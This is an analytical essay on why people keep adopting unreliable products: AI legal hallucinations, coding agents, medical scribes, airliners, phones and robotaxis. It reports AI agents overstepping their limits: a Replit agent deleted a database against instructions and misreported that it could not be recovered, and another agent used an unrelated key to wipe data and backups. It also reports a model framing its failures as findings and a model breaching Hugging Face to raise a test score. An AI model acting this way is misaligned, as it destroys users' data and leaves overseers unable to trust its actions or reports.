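*Mata v. Avianca* became famous, and Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. He later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), a blog post about the database.

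Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the database. It has grown quickly:

| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The first two counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the third from the database itself, and the last from the legal-technology company Vaquill, which checked the database in October. Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were in the United States. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, reports that a separate British list, which includes suspected cases, grew from 76 in early September 2026 to 100 by late October.

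Charlotin's database includes a case if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. This is usually a fake citation, but it can also be a false quotation or an invented argument. The database also includes a few cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, that a lawyer caught before filing, or that a judge ignored.

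It therefore doesn't measure how often AI makes mistakes in legal work. Nobody knows how many court documents people wrote with AI, including the correct ones, and that number is needed to calculate the error rate. The number of cases could even rise while AI became safer to use, just as yearly road deaths rose while deaths per mile fell.

Better detection could also explain some of the growth. eDiscovery Today doubts this, because better detection should also have turned up many more fake citations from 2023 and 2024. But judges and opposing lawyers now have more reason to check new documents, and few of them will go back to old ones. The steady rate of five a day since December 2025 is just as hard to interpret. Lawyers may have become more careful as more of them used AI, or Charlotin may have reached the limit of how many cases he can process.

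### Who gets caught, and what it costs them

Many of the people who cite fake cases are not lawyers. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that most of the year's AI errors in British courts came from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals. People who cannot afford a lawyer have only poor alternatives to a chatbot, so they will tolerate more errors. They may also not know how to check a citation.

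The penalties for these people vary widely. An Australian court dismissed the appeal of a man who had cited fictitious authorities, but it did not fine him. A Maine court dismissed a woman's complaint and ordered her to pay the other side's costs. A lawyer has more to lose, because a court can report her to her professional body and her clients can read about it in the newspaper.

Even so, experienced lawyers continue to make the mistake. The Guardian's article describes a senior crown prosecutor who cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI answer shown during an internet search, so she may not have realised she was using AI for legal research. Penalties for careless use of AI are a weak deterrent for such people.

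Courts have mostly responded by demanding checks. One American state changed its rules to require that filings include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited," according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). After a newspaper revealed that a judgment contained fake case law, Quebec's courts adopted guidelines that let judges use AI to correct or translate text they have already written, but not to assess evidence, decide a case or draft the reasons. In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026), the lawyer Kyla Lee describes the guidelines as protecting the rule of law.

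Neither the fines nor the publicity seems to have reduced lawyers' use of AI. In the American Bar Association's technology survey, the share of lawyers who said they used AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, the year after *Mata*.

### Specialised legal tools

People who submitted hallucinated material had most often used general chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Legal publishers sell supposedly safer tools that search a database of real cases and write an answer from the results.

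Varun Magesh and colleagues tested several of these products in 2024 with about 200 legal questions, some of them deliberately misleading. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for the general model GPT-4. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. A real case cited for something it does not say is harder to notice than a case that doesn't exist.

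These results are out of date, because the products now use much newer models. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of ChatGPT, three specialised legal tools and lawyers on about 200 research questions. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The two largest legal publishers did not take part. The score combined accuracy with other qualities, so it doesn't show how often the products hallucinated.

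The lawyers' 69% matters because a lawyer working alone is the alternative to using AI. If that lawyer also gets many questions wrong, a careful user may do better with an AI that makes mistakes. But the AI's mistakes can have worse consequences. A judge will probably just reject a weak argument, but may fine a lawyer for citing a case that the AI invented.

### Programmers' growing use and changing trust

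Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys its visitors every year. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to. The share who already used them had risen sharply since Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), while trust had fallen:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% |
| Trust their accuracy | 43% | 33% |
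| Distrust their accuracy | 30% | 46% |

The programmers' most common complaint in 2025 was answers that were "almost right, but not quite", which 66% had encountered. Almost-right code may run for weeks before anyone finds the mistake, while code that fails immediately is easy to reject. 45% of respondents said debugging AI-written code took more time.

Many articles say that 29% of developers trusted AI in 2025, rather than 33%. The lower figure comes from Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which reported a fall from 40% to 29%. Stack Overflow seems to have counted only those who chose "somewhat trust" (40.3% in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025) and left out the roughly 3% who chose "highly trust". The 33% figure is better because it includes both groups.

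In 2026 the picture appeared to reverse. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announced that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year." (This is a third figure for 2025.) Most of the increase probably comes from a change in the question. In 2025 people could say how much they trusted or distrusted AI's accuracy. In 2026 they chose from these answers:

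| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |

A programmer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could easily have chosen the first answer in 2026 without changing her mind. The new question is more useful in one way, because it covers the conditions under which people trust AI. Nearly half want to be able to check its work, and only one in fifteen trusts it with important decisions. This is close to what the adoption rule predicts for a product that fails fairly often.

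Programmers' use of AI follows a similar pattern. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents do so every day. Among programmers who develop with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they already know, where they can spot mistakes, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair the live systems that customers depend on.

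That caution may be weakening. In 2024, only 4.5% of AI users had it help with deployment and monitoring. The two questions differ, but a rise from 4.5% to 20% is too large to dismiss as a change of wording. Programmers are also giving AI more freedom to act. The share using agents rose from 31% in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

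Respondents to all these surveys may not represent programmers in general. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* warns that they choose to take part and hear about the survey mainly through Stack Overflow itself. The number of responses also fell from about 49,000 in 2025 to about 31,000 in 2026. Some of the missing respondents may have stopped visiting the site because they now ask a chatbot instead, in which case the survey understates both use of AI and trust in it.

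### When coding agents delete data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission. It deleted his production database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. The company separated development databases from live ones, made it easier to restore lost data, and worked on a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan but not carry it out. The incident received a lot of publicity, but Replit's annualised revenue continued to grow, from about $100 million in June 2025 to about $150 million by September.

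According to the Financial Times, Amazon engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a service that shows customers what they spend on cloud computing in December 2025. The agent deleted and recreated the environment in which the service ran, which interrupted the service for 13 hours in part of China. Amazon blamed human error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that any other tool could have done the same. It then required a second person to approve access to production systems.

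In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds. The agent had found an access key in a file unrelated to its task, and the key also let it delete the company's recent backups. Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered the data and changed its system to delay such deletions.

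Amazon's explanation is partly right, since a human programmer with the same permissions could also have deleted the wrong thing. But people give agents these permissions because they expect sensible behaviour, and an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone has time to stop it.

Replit and Railway made the consequences of a destructive command easier to undo, and Amazon added a check by a second person. In the adoption rule, these repairs reduce the loss L or catch more of the failures, but they leave the failure rate p unchanged because an agent is no less likely to choose a destructive command. Engineers made cheap disks useful in the same way, and the approach can work just as well for agents if every dangerous action passes through the safeguard. The PocketOS agent got around its expected limits by using a key that nobody had meant to give it.

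Neither these three incidents nor Charlotin's database shows how often AI fails. Companies have good reasons to keep such accidents quiet, and the public rarely hears about the millions of tasks that agents complete without an accident.

### Invented sentences in medical records

Errors in medicine are harder to discover than a missing database. Many doctors now use an AI scribe, a program that records and transcribes a conversation with a patient, then drafts the medical note. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it.

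*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, on more than 13,000 short recordings. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these passages were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence or made a false claim about someone. The problem was worse for people with aphasia, a language disorder, partly because their speech contained longer pauses, and Whisper sometimes filled silences with text.

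OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings, but in October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a scribe built on it by the company Nabla. The tool had transcribed an estimated 7 million medical visits. Nabla knew that Whisper could hallucinate and had adapted the model for medical use, but it deleted the original recordings for data-safety reasons, so doctors could not check their notes against them.

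Better models have since overtaken Whisper, but a scribe can also make mistakes when it turns an accurate transcript into a note. Asgari and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked for a company that makes scribes, had clinicians check about 13,000 sentences in 450 AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

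The researchers found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. Because a note has about 29 sentences, the 191 hallucinated sentences amount to roughly two for every five notes, and the 84 serious ones to nearly one for every five. Some of these notes came from experimental versions of the system that performed much worse than the best one, so doctors who use a finished product should see fewer errors.

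Ontario approved 20 AI scribes for doctors even though its own tests had found serious mistakes, according to a 2026 review by the province's auditor general. In simulated conversations, nine of the scribes invented information, 12 recorded the wrong drug, and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health. The province tested each scribe on only a couple of conversations, so these results don't show how often a typical note contains an error. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the score the province used to choose between suppliers.

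### Why doctors use scribes anyway

The Permanente Medical Group, a large American medical practice, reported in 2025 that more than 7,000 of its doctors had used AI scribes during about 2.6 million visits over 63 weeks. It estimated that the scribes had saved 15,791 hours of paperwork. That is about 22 seconds per visit, so a doctor who spent an extra half-minute checking each note for errors would lose the whole saving.

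A randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, also found modest benefits. Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to their usual method. Doctors using Nabla's scribe spent 9.5% less time on each note than the comparison group, while those using Microsoft's showed no clear time saving. The doctors reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and the researchers recorded one mild patient-safety event.

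The doctors in the trial used their scribes in only about a third of visits. Some may have avoided them when a mistake would have been serious, but others may have forgotten, found the tool awkward or had a patient who did not want to be recorded. Doctors may also value scribes for reasons other than speed. They can look at the patient instead of a keyboard, and correcting a draft may tire them less than writing a note from scratch at the end of the day.

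Doctors without AI scribes also make mistakes in their notes. Those who write from memory forget things, and those who type during the visit may miss what the patient is saying. A fair test would compare errors in the final, signed notes of doctors with and without scribes, because counting mistakes in AI drafts overstates the harm if doctors correct them. Measuring only the minutes saved overstates the benefit if doctors leave those mistakes in the notes.

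### A test on real office work

Most tests of AI accuracy use short questions with clear answers. Epoch AI, a research group, instead gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. In the October 2026 round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

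The models scored 65% because they met about that share of the requirements, but they failed every task, since Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, and someone who read only the finished report might have believed it.

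The following month Epoch tested six models, including newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. In the October round, Hong and colleagues had found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgement.

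Epoch's results make AI look less useful than it is, because the group drops tasks once a model can do them. It removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and it now partly automates that step. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect Epoch to hand over a small task like this once a model had shown it could do it. Even a model that fails every task can save time if fixing its draft is quicker than starting from scratch.

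### Did costly errors change behaviour?

There is no good evidence that large numbers of users gave up AI in any of the three fields. Use may still be lower than it would have been without the fines and accidents. To find out, researchers could compare AI use among lawyers in courts that punish fake citations severely with use among similar lawyers in courts that do not.

Programmers have most clearly restricted their use of AI. They mostly give it work they can check, and few let it run live systems. Unlike lawyers and doctors, they can run the code and often see when it fails, which gives them a reason to adjust their trust from one task to the next.

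Lawyers should find it easy to avoid the worst mistake, citing a case that doesn't exist, because looking up a case takes only a few minutes. Their opponents also have a strong incentive to check. The continued growth of Charlotin's database suggests that some lawyers still don't check, despite the risk of a public penalty, although the database includes only those who were caught and can't show how many others became more careful.

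Of the three professions, doctors have the weakest incentive to check AI output. A false sentence in a medical record may do no harm for years, and when it does, the patient suffers more than the doctor who signed the note. The harm may be impossible to trace to the AI scribe. Medicine would have the strictest checks if caution depended only on errors, but a doctor who saves 22 seconds per visit has almost no time to make them.

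## When unreliability has stopped a product

The Xbox 360, the early car and the chatbot all succeeded despite well-known faults, but a list of such successes leaves out the flawed products that failed. Treating the successes as typical of all flawed products is survivorship bias. If companies launched 1,000 seriously flawed products and customers forgave 50 of them, readers of a book about only those 50 could not tell whether customers forgive 5% of flawed products or 95%.

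The research by Tellis and Golder that Gabriel quoted shows how much this can matter. Earlier studies had found that pioneers tend to lead their markets, but they mostly covered companies that still existed. Tellis and Golder found many pioneers that had failed by using reports from when each market was new. Nobody seems to have done the same for unreliable products. It would be difficult, because companies cancel most bad products before release or sell few of them, and nobody records how often they broke.

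A single counterexample refutes the broad claim that people won't accept unreliable products, even if survivorship bias made that example easier to find. But anyone predicting whether people will accept the next unreliable product has to look at failures too.

### The de Havilland Comet

The Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers for the British airline BOAC on 2 May 1952. It was much faster than any propeller airliner. Between May 1953 and April 1954, three Comets from a fleet of about twenty broke up in the air, killing all 99 people aboard.

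Investigators blamed the first of these crashes, near Calcutta, on a thunderstorm. After the next, near Elba in January 1954, BOAC stopped its Comet flights. Engineers could not find the cause, so they modified the planes to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet crashed near Naples, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

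Engineers then put a complete Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to simulate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The cause was metal fatigue, in which small cracks grow each time the metal is stretched. De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and its test section had survived more than 15,000 cycles. But the company had first pressurized that section well above normal, which happened to strengthen the metal where cracks would otherwise have started. The planes lost near Elba and Naples had made only about 1,300 and 900 flights.

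A redesigned Comet carried passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958, about three weeks before the Boeing 707 did. De Havilland built 114 Comets of all types, while Boeing built more than 800 707s for airlines. The crashes set de Havilland back four years, but the 707 was also larger and could fly further, so it might have outsold the Comet anyway. Airlines gave up the original Comet for good, but not jets.

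### The Samsung Galaxy Note 7

Samsung released the Galaxy Note 7, an expensive smartphone, on 19 August 2016. Some of the batteries caught fire. On 2 September Samsung stopped sales and offered to replace 2.5 million phones, but some of the replacements burned too, including one aboard an airliner that was waiting to take off. Samsung ended production on 11 October, and the United States banned the phone from all flights a few days later. Samsung expected to lose more than $5 billion in profit.

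The phone's failure rate was tiny. When American regulators announced a formal recall in mid-September, they had 92 reports of overheating among about a million phones, or 0.009%. Even allowing for the phone's four weeks on sale, that was far below the Xbox 360's rate of almost 24% over two years.

The adoption rule explains why customers could tolerate the Xbox but not the Note 7. Suppose a Note 7 was worth $100 more to its owner than the best rival phone, and a fire would do her $100,000 of harm on average. Her tolerance threshold is then about 0.1%, or one phone in 1,000. If phones had kept catching fire at the early rate for two years, about one in 400 would have burned, so she should switch. Even a small risk was too much because rival phones were nearly as good.

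By December, Americans had returned about 93% of the 1.9 million phones covered by Samsung's recall, which left more than 130,000 in people's hands. A software update could not repair the batteries, but Samsung sent out one that made the remaining phones useless by stopping them from charging.

In January 2017 Samsung announced that batteries from two suppliers had different defects. The damage to its reputation did not last. It released another Note that year and made a record annual profit.

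### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157. In each crash, a single faulty sensor led a flight-control program to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left the program out of the pilots' manuals.

After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, estimated internally that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the program. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on a correction. The Ethiopian plane crashed a little over four months later. China banned the MAX the next day, most other countries followed, and the FAA did so on 13 March.

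Carlsmith cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an expensive safety failure. He estimates about $20 billion in direct costs, plus tens of billions in cancelled orders, which gives a fair idea of the scale, although he wrongly dates the crashes to 2017. The example is weaker evidence that such costs prevent unsafe releases, because Boeing had strong financial reasons to avoid the crashes and still put the program into service.

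The ban ended in November 2020, after twenty months, when the FAA let the MAX fly again with revised software that compared readings from two sensors and could no longer overpower the pilots. Airlines had fewer than 400 of the planes before the ban and have received many more since. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 similar planes for about three weeks before letting them return to service.

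Airlines had few alternatives to the MAX. Airbus makes a comparable plane, but an airline that cancelled its Boeing order would have had to wait years for one and then retrain its pilots. Passengers rarely choose a flight by the model of aircraft, so their opinion of the MAX had little direct effect on sales.

### Carlsmith's forecast about self-driving cars

In 2021, Carlsmith predicted that self-driving cars would probably be "quite safe" by the time they were widely used, and perhaps too safe, meaning they could have replaced more dangerous human drivers earlier. Two companies that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco provide a partial test.

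On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators.

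Days before the accident, Cruise had published an analysis in which its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. General Motors still stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, citing the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. The accident made that expansion slower and more expensive, but Cruise might have survived if it had been profitable.

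Its competitor Waymo kept growing. It gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Over about 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, by the company's own analysis. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance.

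Waymo has an interest in this result, but an outside study supports it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

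Neither study settles whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. At the 2024 national death rate, ordinary traffic would produce only about three deaths in 270 million miles, so one or two fatal accidents could change the comparison completely.

Carlsmith's forecast looks right so far, but driverless cars have driven too little to test it properly. Waymo's total driverless miles up to June 2026 are less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. Whether the forecast is right also depends on what counts as a self-driving car. Millions of Teslas have software that steers and brakes while a human supervises, and that software spread while federal investigators were studying its crashes. Scientific American cites Tesla and Cruise as a warning that driving software needs explicit safety rules as well as machine learning.

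### California's freeway ban

California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. On 5 November, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo told reporters that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

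Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Safety problems had now halted its freeway rides in California twice that year, Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the fault. Its cars still drive on city streets.

California had reason to ban Waymo's cars from freeways even though they crash much less often than human drivers. Their average crash rate comes mostly from ordinary driving, so it is weak evidence of how they behave around a closed lane full of workers. The cars had already entered construction zones in May, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state acted after earlier corrections had failed to stop the problem. The cars also run the same software, so they are more likely than human drivers to make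 the same mistake as one another, and three Waymos did so on the same day.

### Should slightly safer cars wait?

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars would lead to more deaths. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all the futures they simulated, sometimes hundreds of thousands more, partly because companies improve their cars by driving them.

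Round numbers illustrate the argument against waiting for safer self-driving cars. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and self-driving cars take over half of all driving. Cars that are 10% safer would save 2,000 lives a year, or 20,000 over ten years. Cars that are 75% safer would save 15,000 a year, but waiting ten years for them would lose the 20,000 lives that the earlier cars could have saved.

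That result could reverse if early accidents turned the public against the technology. In this example, a backlash that delayed the safer cars by more than 16 months would lead to more deaths than early use had prevented. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that people may forgive fewer mistakes from machines than from other people. Cruise's accident is somewhat reassuring, because it did lasting damage to Cruise but did not stop Waymo from expanding. However, cars only 10% safer than human drivers would have many more accidents than Waymo's do.

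Companies may also overstate how safe their cars are. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly if there isn't enough regulation or clear standards. A policy of allowing cars that are 10% safer works only if someone independent can measure the improvement.

### Do institutions keep unreliable AI out?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor see the long development of self-driving cars as normal for high-stakes technology. They contrast it with that of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies could move them into harder traffic only after they had handled easier traffic. Regulators often enforce this kind of caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for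 medical devices.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because it is harder to test a complicated model for every situation that might arise.

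That is good evidence that institutions adopt new methods slowly, but not that they reject unreliable ones. The study, which both men co-wrote, criticized these simple systems and argued that they often fail on their own terms. Courts and welfare agencies had been using some of the systems for years.

Their medical example has a similar problem. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In practice it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. Hospitals are supposed to be cautious, but hundreds in America had accepted Epic's figures and adopted the tool before outside researchers discovered these failures.

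*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, agrees that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use this to play down AI's effects. Their position has since shifted a little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the day before California's freeway ban, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will set the pace of change. They now also criticise excessive caution, citing "the resistance to self-driving cars despite their being safer than humans".

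Institutions have resisted cars that may be fairly safe and adopted a bad sepsis tool. High stakes slow adoption, but the delay protects people only if someone uses the time to measure how often the product fails.

### Anthropic's pause

Most of these products reached the public before anyone stopped them, but the AI company Anthropic paused a release in advance. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced, until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful uses such as cyberattacks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

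In the same essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic was postponing the start of training for its next model from November to at least January, to improve security and alignment. Journalists sometimes confuse the two delays. No particular incident prompted the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The pause on releases is a counterexample to the idea that competition always forces companies to ship. Customers would presumably have bought the new models, since the filters protect other people more than they protect the customer. Amodei said American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company can lose its lead after even a short delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though they had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons.

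The pause is also a limited kind of restraint. Anthropic continued to sell its existing models, and nobody outside the company can make it keep the pause or make its competitors do the same. LeCun expected developers not to build unsafe systems at all, but Anthropic built the models and is working on the filters so that it can sell them. Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

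Amodei describes a way for one company's caution to spread. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He is describing his own company's influence, so confirming the claim would take evidence from its competitors.

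OpenAI has also paused model training, but after an accident. An AI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Conditions for rejection

Several conditions seem to make people stop using an unreliable product, but some of the successful products met them too:

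| Product | Outcome | Failures visible | Traceable to the product | Severe for the customer | Easy to replace | Regulator could halt use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Withdrawn, later redesigned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Note 7 | Withdrawn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 737 MAX | Paused | Yes | After the second crash | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Cruise | Closed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
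| Early cars | Spread | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Xbox 360 | Spread | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| CrowdStrike | Kept its customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbots | Spread | Often not | Partly | Seldom | Not by an error-free one | In few places |

Visible failures are not enough to stop a product. The Xbox survived even though everyone could see the red lights when it failed. Failures that are hard to see, such as the invented sentences in AI-written medical notes, probably do help a product, because people can't object to mistakes they haven't noticed.

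It matters more whether people can trace the harm to the product. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing could point to the crew's handling of the emergency. The FAA grounded the MAX when satellite data showed that the Ethiopian plane had followed a similar path. Early car makers avoided similar action for decades because people mostly blamed drivers and pedestrians. But Microsoft and CrowdStrike kept their customers after admitting that their products were at fault.

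The severity of the harm explains less than one might expect about which products were stopped. Cars and CrowdStrike's software stayed on the market, though cars killed far more people than the Comet did and the CrowdStrike outage cost Delta hundreds of millions of dollars. Cruise's robotaxi service was halted after one of its cars dragged a woman who was not a customer.

Ease of replacement better explains when unreliability stops a product. A Note 7 owner could buy another phone the same day, while early motorists' only alternatives were slow horses and trains on fixed lines, and CrowdStrike's customers would have needed a lot of time and money to change software. Switching helps only if the replacement lacks the same fault, and although people can change chatbots in a minute, the new one will also make things up.

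The presence of a regulator with the power to halt use is the explanation that best fits these cases. British officials grounded the Comet, aviation authorities grounded the MAX, and California suspended Cruise. Samsung acted before its regulators did, but they could have forced it to. No regulator had comparable power over the Xbox, CrowdStrike or the cars of 1909. Italy's data-protection authority stopped ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023, mainly over privacy.

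Eight hand-picked cases cannot prove that regulators determine whether unreliability stops a product. Governments tend to create regulators where failures kill people, so aviation would probably be cautious even with weaker ones. Regulators also tolerate considerable risk. The FAA let the MAX keep flying after its own estimate of the danger was alarming, and American regulators have been able to order car recalls since 1966 but have never tried to stop people from driving.

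A product's age may matter as much as any of these conditions. None of the four halted products had served paying customers for two years when the decisive halt came. About twenty Comets and fewer than 400 MAXs were in service, and airlines had older planes to replace them. By contrast, Americans already owned more than 10 million motor vehicles when they were angriest about road deaths, in the 1920s. ChatGPT is four years old and has 1.2 billion weekly users, so a regulator trying to halt it now would face far more resistance than in its first months.

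## Whether the failures of misaligned AI resemble those of software and cars

People have kept using consoles, cars and chatbots despite faults that were public knowledge. Anyone who wants to draw a lesson about dangerous AI from this record has to argue by analogy:

1. People widely adopt unreliable products if the products are useful enough.
2. A misaligned AI can be useful.
3. Misalignment is a kind of unreliability.
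4. Therefore, people may deploy misaligned AI.

There is plenty of evidence that people adopt unreliable products, although regulators and better alternatives have stopped some of these products. A misaligned AI can plausibly be useful too, since a system with the wrong aims, like Carlsmith's chimpanzees, can still do excellent work.

The weakest step in the argument from precedent is the claim that misalignment is a kind of unreliability. That claim is literally true, because a misaligned system sometimes fails to do what it should. But people tolerated the Xbox 360 and the Model T partly because they could see the faults, each failure did limited harm, and someone could repair the product afterwards. With a misaligned AI, the faults might be hidden, the harm from a single failure might not be limited, and repair might not be possible afterwards.

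### Slight and severe misalignment

The meaning of "misaligned" can also change during the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. This AI is misaligned, because nobody wanted it to have that goal, but hardly a threat. An AI that would take power from humanity has to be misaligned in a much stronger sense. It might care far too little about the harm of doing so, or care so much about something else that the harm seems worth it.

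Thorstad doubts that developers will build systems with aims as bad as that. Many standard examples involve simple programs that learned the wrong goal. One program, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Language models understand instructions much better. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

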